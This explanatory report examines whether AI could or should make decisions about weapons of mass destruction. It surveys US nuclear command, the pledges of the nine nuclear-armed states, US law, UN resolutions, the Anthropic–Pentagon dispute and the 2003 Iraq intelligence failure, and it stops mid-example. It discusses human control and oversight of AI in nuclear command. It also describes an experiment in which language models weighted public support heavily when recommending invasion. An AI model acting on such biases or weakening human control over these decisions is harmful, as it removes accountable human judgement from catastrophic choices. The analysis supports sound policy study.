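# Whether AI could make decisions about weapons of mass destruction, and the case for human judgement

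## What decisions about weapons of mass destruction could an AI make?

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and in many definitions radiological ones, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Governments try to find out who has them and decide how to respond, and the few that own nuclear weapons must also decide whether and when to fire them. People make these decisions today with substantial help from machines, and artificial intelligence (AI) is providing more of that help. Would AI do better than the governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist? The answer depends on which decision is involved and on what it means for a machine to "decide" anything.

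### What the term covers

The standard definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948, when the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments had to specify which weapons were outside its remit. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990) quotes the definition, which covers atomic explosive weapons, "radioactive material weapons", lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect".

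That last clause leaves the category open, and officials have never fully agreed on what belongs in it. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, counted more than 40 definitions with some official or semi-official standing, most of them variants of five. The US Department of Defense had adopted several inconsistent ones. In December 2025 President Donald Trump extended the term further by designating illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. The White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) justifies this by describing the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". One commentator told PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet, that the label could provide a "political hook for military action", though he thought presidents hardly needed one. So before a machine could report whether a country has weapons of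 mass destruction, someone would have to choose which definition it uses, and in some cases that choice would determine the answer.

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban those two kinds of weapon outright, and nearly every state has joined both. A member state therefore cannot lawfully decide to use anthrax or nerve gas. It can lawfully decide only whether someone is making such a weapon (detection), who released it (attribution) and how to respond. States do still face decisions about using nuclear weapons, since those that own them keep forces ready and plan for their use.

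### Five decisions, and who makes them now

The United States is a convenient example because it publishes more than most countries about who decides what.

The first decision is whether someone has such weapons at all. In Washington this falls to the intelligence community, which the political scientists Erskine and Miller (2026) describe in *Computer says, “war”* as 18 loosely overseen organisations with a combined budget above $100 billion a year. Even with that budget, the question is hard to answer, because the equipment that makes a medicine can also make a pathogen into a weapon. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists therefore think nobody can truly verify the ban on biological weapons. At the United Nations in September 2025, Trump proposed "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel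 found experts divided over how much AI could help and none who expected it to solve the verification problem alone. A year later, member states were still negotiating over verification, with five days of talks left before their working group's final report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The next decision is whether to use force over the weapons. The US Constitution divides the power to make war between Congress and the president, and lawyers have argued about the boundary since the founding. Mulligan explains in *Can Congress Limit President's Power To Launch Nuclear Weapons?* that courts have mostly stayed out of the dispute. In practice, presidents have claimed wide freedom to act.

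A third decision, which arises only in an emergency, is whether a warning of attack is real. Radars and infrared satellites feed a system that assesses whether an attack is under way. The system's main safeguard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is to draw on two independent sources that work by different physical principles. Military leaders then take the assessment to the president in an emergency conference.

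Only the president can decide to use US nuclear weapons. The president can consult advisers but doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who think this would leave the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. The president could also order a first strike, which the United States has never ruled out, without the time pressure of an incoming missile.

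The last decision is how to carry out the order, which means choosing a prepared plan, weapons and targets. US Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, passes the work down to crews in bombers, submarines and missile silos. Officers must follow a lawful order. The Congressional Research Service expects that officers who doubted an order's legality would be more likely to consult and seek changes than to refuse it.

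An AI could be excellent at some of these decisions and dangerous at others, because they differ in how much time they allow and whether they can be reversed. An intelligence agency can spend years deciding whether a factory makes nerve gas, and can reopen the question when new evidence comes in. A missile warning leaves only minutes to decide, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

### Acting, recommending and selecting

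The clearest case of a machine making a decision is *delegation*, in which people give a system authority to act without a person approving each action. Erskine and Miller's example is automated self-defence, where a state lets machines respond to an attack faster than people could. They cite a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which unmanned underwater vehicles from two countries meet, one fails to recognise a warning shot as a warning, and the exchange escalates into a war that neither government chose.

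A machine can also provide *decision support*, in which it gathers, sorts or assesses information, or recommends an action, while the formal decision stays with a person. For example, US special forces have reportedly worked with contractors on a tool that forecast Taliban attacks, but a commander could ignore its forecasts.

An AI that selects what a person sees is also supporting their decision, though this is easy to overlook because it gives no advice. Fluegel suggests that AI could scan public sources for hints of covert biological weapons programmes. If such a system read 40,000 documents and passed 40 to an analyst, the analyst would have full authority over the conclusion but wouldn't know what was in the other 39,960. Something similar already happens with targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Central Command reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System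 in the US-Israeli war against Iran, which gets information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The system is faster because software does the sifting that staff officers used to do.

AI seems more likely to influence decisions about nuclear use by recommending or selecting options. Erskine and Miller find very little interest anywhere in letting a machine make the launch decision. They worry more about a leader who formally decides but in effect endorses outputs without being able to understand or check them. They also doubt that there would be only one system. Rival agencies would probably build their own, and the president might receive several AI assessments that disagree, or a blend containing only the points they share.

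Regulators have given this upstream software less attention than weapons because a program that summarises intelligence doesn't look like a weapon. That may be changing, as *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

### Where the person stands, and what kind of machine it is

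Discussions of military AI usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop". If a missile-defence battery tracks an incoming missile but cannot fire until an officer approves, there is a *human in the loop*. If it fires by itself while an officer watches and can stop it, there is a *human on the loop*. If it fires and nobody can step in, the human is *out of the loop*.

People use these terms inconsistently. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The United States has its own definitions in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Even so, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" weapons, which correspond roughly to a human in the loop, with "operator-supervised" ones, which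 correspond to a human on the loop. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect commanders' ability to exercise judgement if the revision brought weapons into service faster.

Keeping a human in the loop also does not determine how much that person contributes to the decision. An officer is in the loop whether they approve a launch after an hour with the raw data or after four seconds with a green light. When nuclear-armed states promise to keep a human in the loop, the promise has real value, but how much depends on the time and information that person gets, and on whether people check what machines tell them.

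The type of machine involved also matters. The oldest type is rule-based automation. For example, an alarm that sounds only when a radar and a satellite both indicate a launch follows a rule an engineer wrote. Other people can read the rule and dispute it. It fails in cases the engineer didn't foresee.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following a written rule. Engineers show it thousands of labelled examples, such as infrared images marked "launch" or "no launch", and it learns to sort new ones. The Global Challenges Foundation, which studies catastrophic risks, warns that trained systems can behave unpredictably in situations outside their training data. This matters here because no one has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so a classifier meant to recognise one has to learn from test launches and simulations.

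A large language model (LLM), such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, learns from text and answers in words. It can summarise a thousand intelligence reports or draft the case for an invasion, so it could take part in any of the five decisions. Erskine and Miller argue that an LLM predicts which symbol is likely to come next, so it isn't seeking truth even when its output is true, and that such models "always make things up". This is a defensible description of the mechanism but a poor guide to reliability. The mechanism alone doesn't establish how often the output is true, but researchers can measure the error rate on a given task. Their sounder warning is that a fluent, well-organised answer is no evidence that anything has checked it.

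### The case for trusting the machine

Optimists about using AI in these decisions claim that an AI would not have misreported Iraq's weapons, as the American and British governments did, or ignored the record of failed regime change. Regime change here means removing another state's government by force or covert action.

The strongest version of the argument is that a machine lacks the motives that can distort human judgement. The officials who judged the Iraqi evidence had careers to protect, and the leaders above them had elections to win and public positions to defend. A machine has no such interests and no pride, so it loses nothing by reporting that the evidence is thin or by reversing an earlier report. A cabinet also tends to remember the last war, or the last one that went well, while a model is trained on the histories of all of them and forgets nothing. On this view, its reports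 would follow the evidence and its advice would draw on the whole historical record.

This idea is common, but it is not the thesis of any prominent author. Erskine and Miller quote the writer Tom Nichols on defence analysts who wonder whether AI, being faster and more dispassionate, could relieve some of the burden of nuclear decisions. Nichols calls the idea "spectacularly dangerous". The closest to a direct statement is a personal blog post, *If an AI Had Been in Command*, by a technology and cybersecurity worker who asked an AI system to plan for a fictional war in a region like the Middle East. The system's plan put analysis before action and required an exit plan before starting. The blogger observes that AI systems do not feel domestic political pressure as leaders do, but still wants humans to choose. The exercise is weak evidence because the prompt told the system that an AI would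 probably have done a better job.

The reasoning rests on three assumptions. The first is that the failure over Iraq came mainly from motive, since a machine without motives would still be misled by bad evidence. The second is that a model that has the historical record will give it weight. The third is that the machine is free of the pressures that distort people's judgement, including any it might pick up from its makers, its users or the text it learned from. Even if all three held, the reasoning would support a machine's judgement only on who has the weapons and whether to use force over them. It would not extend to judging missile warnings, because career pressures don't cause faulty warnings.

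There is already some evidence on the point about elections, and it is unfavourable. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked whether an AI president would have invaded Iraq in 2003, and put language models in the place of a national leader to find out what influences their decisions. One of the five scenarios describes Iraq without naming it: a country under sanctions since a war twelve years earlier, intelligence warnings that it may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, 200,000 troops nearby and a plan to topple the regime. Chupilkin varied seven facts, each between a high and a low value, which gives 128 versions of each scenario. The model, GPT-4o mini, answered every version 100 times with a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

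In the Iraq-like scenario, the average score was about 33. Raising domestic support for the war from 25 to 65 per cent added about 24 points, and a high chance of victory added almost exactly the same amount. The costs of war had much less effect, and of these, civilian deaths had the least effect across all five scenarios. The system therefore treated public support as one of the two strongest reasons to invade. It doesn't face elections, so it presumably learned this from text about leaders who do.

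There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. The prompt told the model to act as a leader and listed domestic support among the facts to consider, and a democracy has good reason to care whether its public supports a war. The models are also old, and they differed greatly in how warlike they were. GPT-4o's average score was 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 39.1, so two governments with the same facts could have received very different advice depending on which company's model they had bought.

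## What do states let machines do in nuclear command, and what do they reserve for people?

No nuclear-armed state openly lets a machine order a nuclear strike, and seven of the nine have said in some form that people will keep that decision. But before a president or prime minister decides, machines have already detected any incoming missiles and helped to draw up the options. States have made much looser promises about this earlier work than about the order itself, where their promises are fairly firm.

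### The American chain, step by step

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communication systems that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

In the United States, the chain starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after it ignites. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it climbs above their horizon. Software does almost all the work at this step. It separates rocket plumes from other bright sources, estimates how many missiles there are and calculates where they will land. People couldn't do this by hand in the time available, and no government proposes that they should.

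People assess whether a warning is real. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which the United States and Canada run together, decide how confident they are in it. They can consider facts that the sensors don't provide, such as whether another country had announced a test launch or a radar had been having problems that week.

No machine has a formal role in the emergency conference that follows with the president, but software has produced nearly all the information the participants discuss, including the number of missiles and the minutes left before they land.

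Planners at US Strategic Command prepare the president's options well in advance, and computers have helped such planners match weapons to targets for decades. With only a few minutes to decide, a president can do little more than choose from these options.

To order a nuclear strike, the US president reads a code from a card, which confirms the president's identity but does not check whether the order is wise. The Pentagon then sends a short encrypted message to the crews, who compare its codes with their own sealed copies. In an underground launch centre for land-based missiles, two officers must act together. Machines encrypt and carry the message, and a missile steers itself after launch, but it cannot leave the silo until people have acted.

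States automate the start of the nuclear command process and its communications most heavily, and leave judgments and choices to people. Most of this automation predates modern AI and follows rules that engineers wrote.

### Where AI has entered so far

Official statements about AI in nuclear command are enthusiastic but short on detail. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the group's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes two heads of Strategic Command. In October 2024 one said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear forces more effectively. In March 2026 his successor said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help the command interpret "vast data streams".

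Neither quotation identifies a step in the launch chain that uses a model. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" as the Pentagon adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their only nuclear example is cybersecurity for the command network. This account is compatible with the quotations, since a headquarters whose analysts use AI every day could fairly call it integral even if no model is involved in attack warning.

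Anything more specific is inference. AI seems most likely to enter nuclear command through planning, because planners have months to work and can check a draft before anyone relies on it, and the Pentagon already used AI for conventional planning in the war against Iran. If the command does bring conventional and nuclear planning closer together, the same tools will probably serve both. This use would be low-risk in the sense that nobody would be in a hurry, but it would still affect the hurried decision later, because the president would be choosing from options that planners had selected with a model's help. Kimball similarly warns that speed could weaken human oversight of both plans and decisions.

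It is harder for outsiders to tell what machines do in early warning. A trained classifier might well sort infrared signals better than older software, but the public would have no way of knowing if a state had made the switch.

### What the nine governments have said

The broadest American commitment is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. An officer who assesses a satellite alert is informing that decision, so on a natural reading the promise covers warning and advice as well as launch. But the word "critical" weakens the promise, because the government decides for itself which actions are critical.

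In a 2022 paper for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States made nearly the same commitment, promising "human control and involvement" over the same class of actions. Britain's policy on defence AI, from the same year, adds that "human political control" of its nuclear weapons will continue at all times, however it uses AI in its strategic systems.

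China's commitment came later and was narrower. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had said so publicly, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. But the statement covers only the decision itself, so a government could use a model to assess the warning and recommend a response, have its leader approve the recommendation in seconds, and still claim to have kept its word.

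Getting more countries to adopt the broader formula has been hard. In February 2023 the United States included it in a draft declaration on responsible military use of AI that it wanted other countries to endorse. The version they endorsed that November left out the sentence on nuclear weapons.

Russia, India and Pakistan bring the count to seven, though their published doctrine is mainly about which people hold the authority. Russian doctrine reserves the decision for the president. India's 2003 doctrine allows nuclear retaliation only on the authority of the civilian political leadership, acting through its Nuclear Command Authority. Pakistan gives the authority to a National Command Authority under the prime minister. Each arrangement implies that a machine may not make the decision, but none specifies what a machine may do beforehand. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for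 sending launch orders if the leadership was dead, and has said little about how much of it is automatic.

The other two are Israel and North Korea. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has published no rules for using them. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. This may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire. The law doesn't explain the mechanism, and outsiders can't tell whether it involves a machine.

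### American law since 2024

Congress first wrote a policy on AI in nuclear command into the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. Section 1638, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It specifies three ways AI might do so: by affecting how the weapons function, by affecting how messages from command authorities are validated, or by eroding the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when people carry out a president's decision.

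The provision calls for human crews to carry out a launch, as well as for a human to decide on it, but it does not cover what the president hears beforehand. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to protect strategic communications and early-warning networks and to make planning more efficient. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes a policy that allows AI in early warning while leaving final authority with people. The statute's wording is a little narrower. It refers to strengthening the *security* of early-warning networks, and protecting a network from hackers is a different job from judging whether missiles are coming. The statute forbids nothing outright, since "should not" creates no offence, and the section does not require anyone to tell Congress if it is ignored.

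In October 2024 the Biden administration turned the wording of the 2022 review into a prohibition on agencies. A framework issued with its national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, barred them from removing the human from the loop for actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which would include the framework. The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and keeps commanders accountable for how they use them, but it never mentions nuclear weapons. It also calls for a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain a replacement for the nuclear prohibition, but neither the public nor foreign governments would be able to read it.

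Observers disagree about whether the US government is becoming more or less cautious about AI. The privacy group EPIC describes the memorandum as removing guardrails in its headline, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) considers the memorandum alongside an executive order from the same week and sees a government becoming more careful after giving AI firms a fairly free hand. EPIC's description fits nuclear command better, because an explicit public prohibition is gone and no public text has replaced it.

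The US Congress may limit AI's role in nuclear launches by law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would bar the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. A separate Senate bill, as summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI "to execute the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. The committee's wording concerns who decides to launch, whereas a ban on using AI to execute a launch could also cover the systems that carry out a human order. Neither measure had become law by the start of December 2026.

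The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. That omission arguably matters more than a ban on letting AI make the launch decision. No president is likely to hand over that decision, so banning it changes little, whereas the Pentagon has a practical reason to want AI for targeting.

### The Pentagon's directive

American officials often cite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as evidence that people remain in charge of military AI. The directive, issued in 2012 and given a major update in 2023, requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has never been clearly defined. The directive also sets tests and senior reviews that a weapon has to pass, but an article in War on the Rocks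 points out that, contrary to common belief, it does not ban any category of autonomous weapon.

The directive has little to do with nuclear command. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A ballistic missile doesn't meet this definition because it flies to coordinates that people gave it. Nor does a program that interprets radar data or ranks strike options. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the directive doesn't set out how the military should use or test AI more generally.

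The directive is also easy to change. Trump's June memorandum ordered a review every year, in addition to the update due by early September. Congress has tried to write parts of the directive into law. The defence act for fiscal 2026 has a section on telling lawmakers about waivers, which appears in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The Senate committee's 2027 draft would go further by putting the directive's review process into statute. It would also require a way to intervene or shut a system down, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure the systems work, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

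### The United Nations votes

The UN General Assembly first took up AI in nuclear command in 2025, in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that affirm this and put it into practice, and to guarantee that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The preamble also covers concerns well beyond launch, including shortened response times, hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking).

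The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. The United States and Russia were among the opponents.

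A companion resolution on military AI in general won more support. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and 5 against, from Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The American delegation, which had supported a similar text a year earlier, objected that the companion resolution could lead to a worldwide regime with "centralized control" of an important technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, treats the vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook and connects it with Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI.

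That may well explain the American vote, but not why Britain and France, whose own promise already covers "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, wouldn't support a text that asked for something so similar. A nuclear-armed state could accept the demand for human control but object to the rest of the text. The resolution opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use, and it asks governments to explain in public how they control their most secret systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, blames great-power rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without.

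### How much the texts bind, and how far they reach

The main texts vary a great deal in legal force and in how much of the chain they cover.

| Text | Legal force | Covers the launch decision? | Covers warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | One administration's policy | Yes | Yes, if "critical" |
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Political promise | Yes | Yes, if "critical" |
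| US–China statement, 2024 | Political promise | Yes | No |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Statute, but only a statement of policy | Yes, and its execution | Only the validation of command messages |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Binding within the Pentagon, which can rewrite it | Hardly | No |
| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Binding if enacted | Yes, as a ban | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Not binding | Yes | Yes |

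The texts that cover the most have the least legal force. Governments have made broad statements in policy papers, but the only proposal in the table that would outlaw anything applies only to the launch decision.

All of them are hard to verify. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in early 2026, inspectors could visit bases and count warheads, but no comparable inspection exists for a command system. A state that showed a rival its warning software would reveal how to fool or attack it, and could install a different version once the inspectors left. Outside observers also can't tell whether an officer studied the evidence or just pressed "accept". The resolution's drafters seem to have understood this, since they asked states only to share information voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

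A promise that nobody can verify still has some value, because a general or an engineer can cite it when a colleague proposes automating another step. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep the promise about the launch order, since few heads of government want to give away their most important power. They have less reason to limit automation in warning and advice, where faster software is tempting and they give up nothing visible by adopting it.

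None of the seven texts covers intelligence about who has weapons of mass destruction. An AI system that judged whether a foreign laboratory was making nerve gas would be outside nuclear command, and it wouldn't count as a weapon under the directive. In the United States, it would fall under general rules about reliable AI and accountable commanders. The optimists' argument about Iraq concerns this kind of judgement, where states have reserved the least for people.

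### What the AI companies forbid

Companies have also set some limits of their own. The best-known dispute over these limits involved Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which had a Pentagon contract and was already supplying models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined in a public statement in February. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and strike targets with no person involved, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the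 company sued.

Neither of the two refusals mentioned nuclear weapons, but a nuclear case came up in the argument. The Washington Post reported in February that a Pentagon official had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a ballistic missile headed for the United States. According to the official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic said this account was false and that it had agreed to let its models support missile defence. In either version, the public dispute was about how to respond to an incoming attack, not about letting Claude order one.

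The companies' ordinary terms mention weapons of mass destruction mainly to stop customers from making them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to culture anthrax is breaking the rules, but an intelligence analyst who asks it whether a foreign government is doing so may be using it as the company intended. In 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy so that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of military activity.

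OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. Under the wording OpenAI published, its system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions where the same rules require a person's approval. A nuclear launch order would presumably be one of those decisions. But the limit comes from government policy, so if the Pentagon rewrote that policy, OpenAI's restriction would change too.

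The June memorandum then made the Pentagon's position a rule for every supplier. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. They must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of at most a year. It is unclear how this applies to refusals that a company has trained into a model. If Claude or GPT declined to help draft a nuclear strike plan, its maker could call the refusal a safety feature, and the Pentagon could say the company was preventing it from using a system it had paid for.

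*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the defence secretary set new reporting requirements and issue voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

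## Would an AI have avoided the false finding on Iraq's weapons?

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons, mobile plants for making more, and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, whose findings Charles Duelfer published in 2004, searched the country and found no nuclear programme after 1991, no biological weapons, no mobile plants and no substantial chemical stockpile.

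The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) is the fullest account of what went wrong. The commission, often called Silberman–Robb after its chairmen, had access to all the documents behind the agencies' judgments and interviewed hundreds of officials. It concluded that the analysts had reported what they believed but had been "dead wrong".

If that is right, the optimists' argument is somewhat weaker, since it blames the failure on motives that a machine wouldn't have. But an AI might still have avoided people's honest mistakes. Given the same files, a current model would probably have rejected the nuclear finding and expressed much less confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, but it would still have rated it likely that Iraq had kept some chemical ones. Nobody can test this cleanly, because current models were trained on text written after the war, which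 includes the answer.

### Why suspicion was reasonable

Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Before the 1991 Gulf War it had hidden a nuclear programme much larger than any intelligence agency suspected, and it admitted only in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. In 1998 it stopped cooperating with United Nations inspectors altogether.

Duelfer's investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had ordered his chemical and biological stocks destroyed in 1991, in secret and without proper records. He wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Duelfer thought only six or seven senior officials knew that Saddam had halted the programmes. Saddam's generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that there were no weapons left.

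An AI would have had no better access to this secret than the analysts had. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry found that the CIA had no human source reporting on the weapons from inside Iraq after 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. An AI couldn't have analysed facts that nobody had collected, though it could have shown readers how few facts there were.

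### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear finding depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the agencies learned about in 2001. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were bodies for an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Department of Energy, as did the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had worked in Iraq.

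The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in the Iraqi rocket and used the same alloy. Iraq had declared this use of the alloy to inspectors in 1996, and the Department of Energy had published the dimensions in August 2001. But the CIA drew confidence from the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, who called rocket use "highly unlikely". The centre's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. They told investigators they had never received the Department of Energy's paper and had no access to the inspectors' information.

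Other checks were just as simple. The NIE treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a less precise version. Iraq was also seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, roughly ten times what it would have needed to make one bomb a year. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

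This is the best case for AI. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can - and Can't - Do for US Intelligence* (2023) predicts that modern tools would have improved the pre-war analysis by, among other things, keeping older or restricted information from getting lost. A model that could search every agency's archive would have found the rocket's dimensions in seconds, and a current one would very likely have concluded that the tubes were for rockets. But a model confined to the army centre's own files would have lacked the same information as its analysts. Much of the gain would therefore have come from letting one agency read another's papers, which officials could have allowed in 2002 without AI.

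### Forgeries, a known liar and Curveball

Some of the bad sources would have been easy to catch. A foreign intelligence service had reported that Niger agreed to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium, and the documents behind the report reached American officials in early October 2002. The document describing the agreement mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, and cited an outdated legal provision. The agencies took months to examine the documents properly, and meanwhile President George W. Bush referred to the alleged deal in his State of the Union address. A language model, or even a simple calendar program, would have caught the wrong weekday at once.

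In another case, the Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that an Iraqi source was a fabricator but didn't withdraw his report. Analysts used it again in the National Intelligence Estimate, and it contributed to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. A database that attached the warning to the report would have been enough to prevent this.

A harder case was Curveball, the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who described mobile plants for making biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and wouldn't let the Americans do so. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001, but didn't try to check whether he was reliable, because it saw itself as a conduit.

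The files on the informant Curveball did contain warnings. An American who met him once, in May 2000, noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. Satellite images showed a wall across the route supposedly taken by the mobile weapons plants he described. A model could usefully have listed these problems on one page. But the CIA's analysts already knew about the wall, and guessed that Iraq had put it up to deceive satellites.

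The strongest warning came in the autumn of 2002, when a representative of the foreign intelligence service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The representative added that the service would deny this if anyone asked officially. In December CIA officers argued heatedly about Curveball at a meeting. The memorandum written afterwards included the judgement that he was credible after "an exhaustive review", and the doubts appeared later in the text. The WMD Commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

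An AI would have read the mild version of the doubts about Curveball. It would also have read that the foreign intelligence service officially stood by him, that his accounts were detailed and technically plausible, and that contractors had confirmed his design could work. It might well have judged him more credible than the officer who heard the doubts in person did. The CIA settled the matter only when it was finally able to interview him, in March 2004. He couldn't explain the wall, and the agency withdrew everything he had reported.

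### When five reports are really one

Curveball's reports had more influence than they deserved, partly because there were so many of them. An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a country has a biological weapons programme. Five reports then arrive saying that it does, and each is three times as likely to appear if the programme exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, each one triples the odds:

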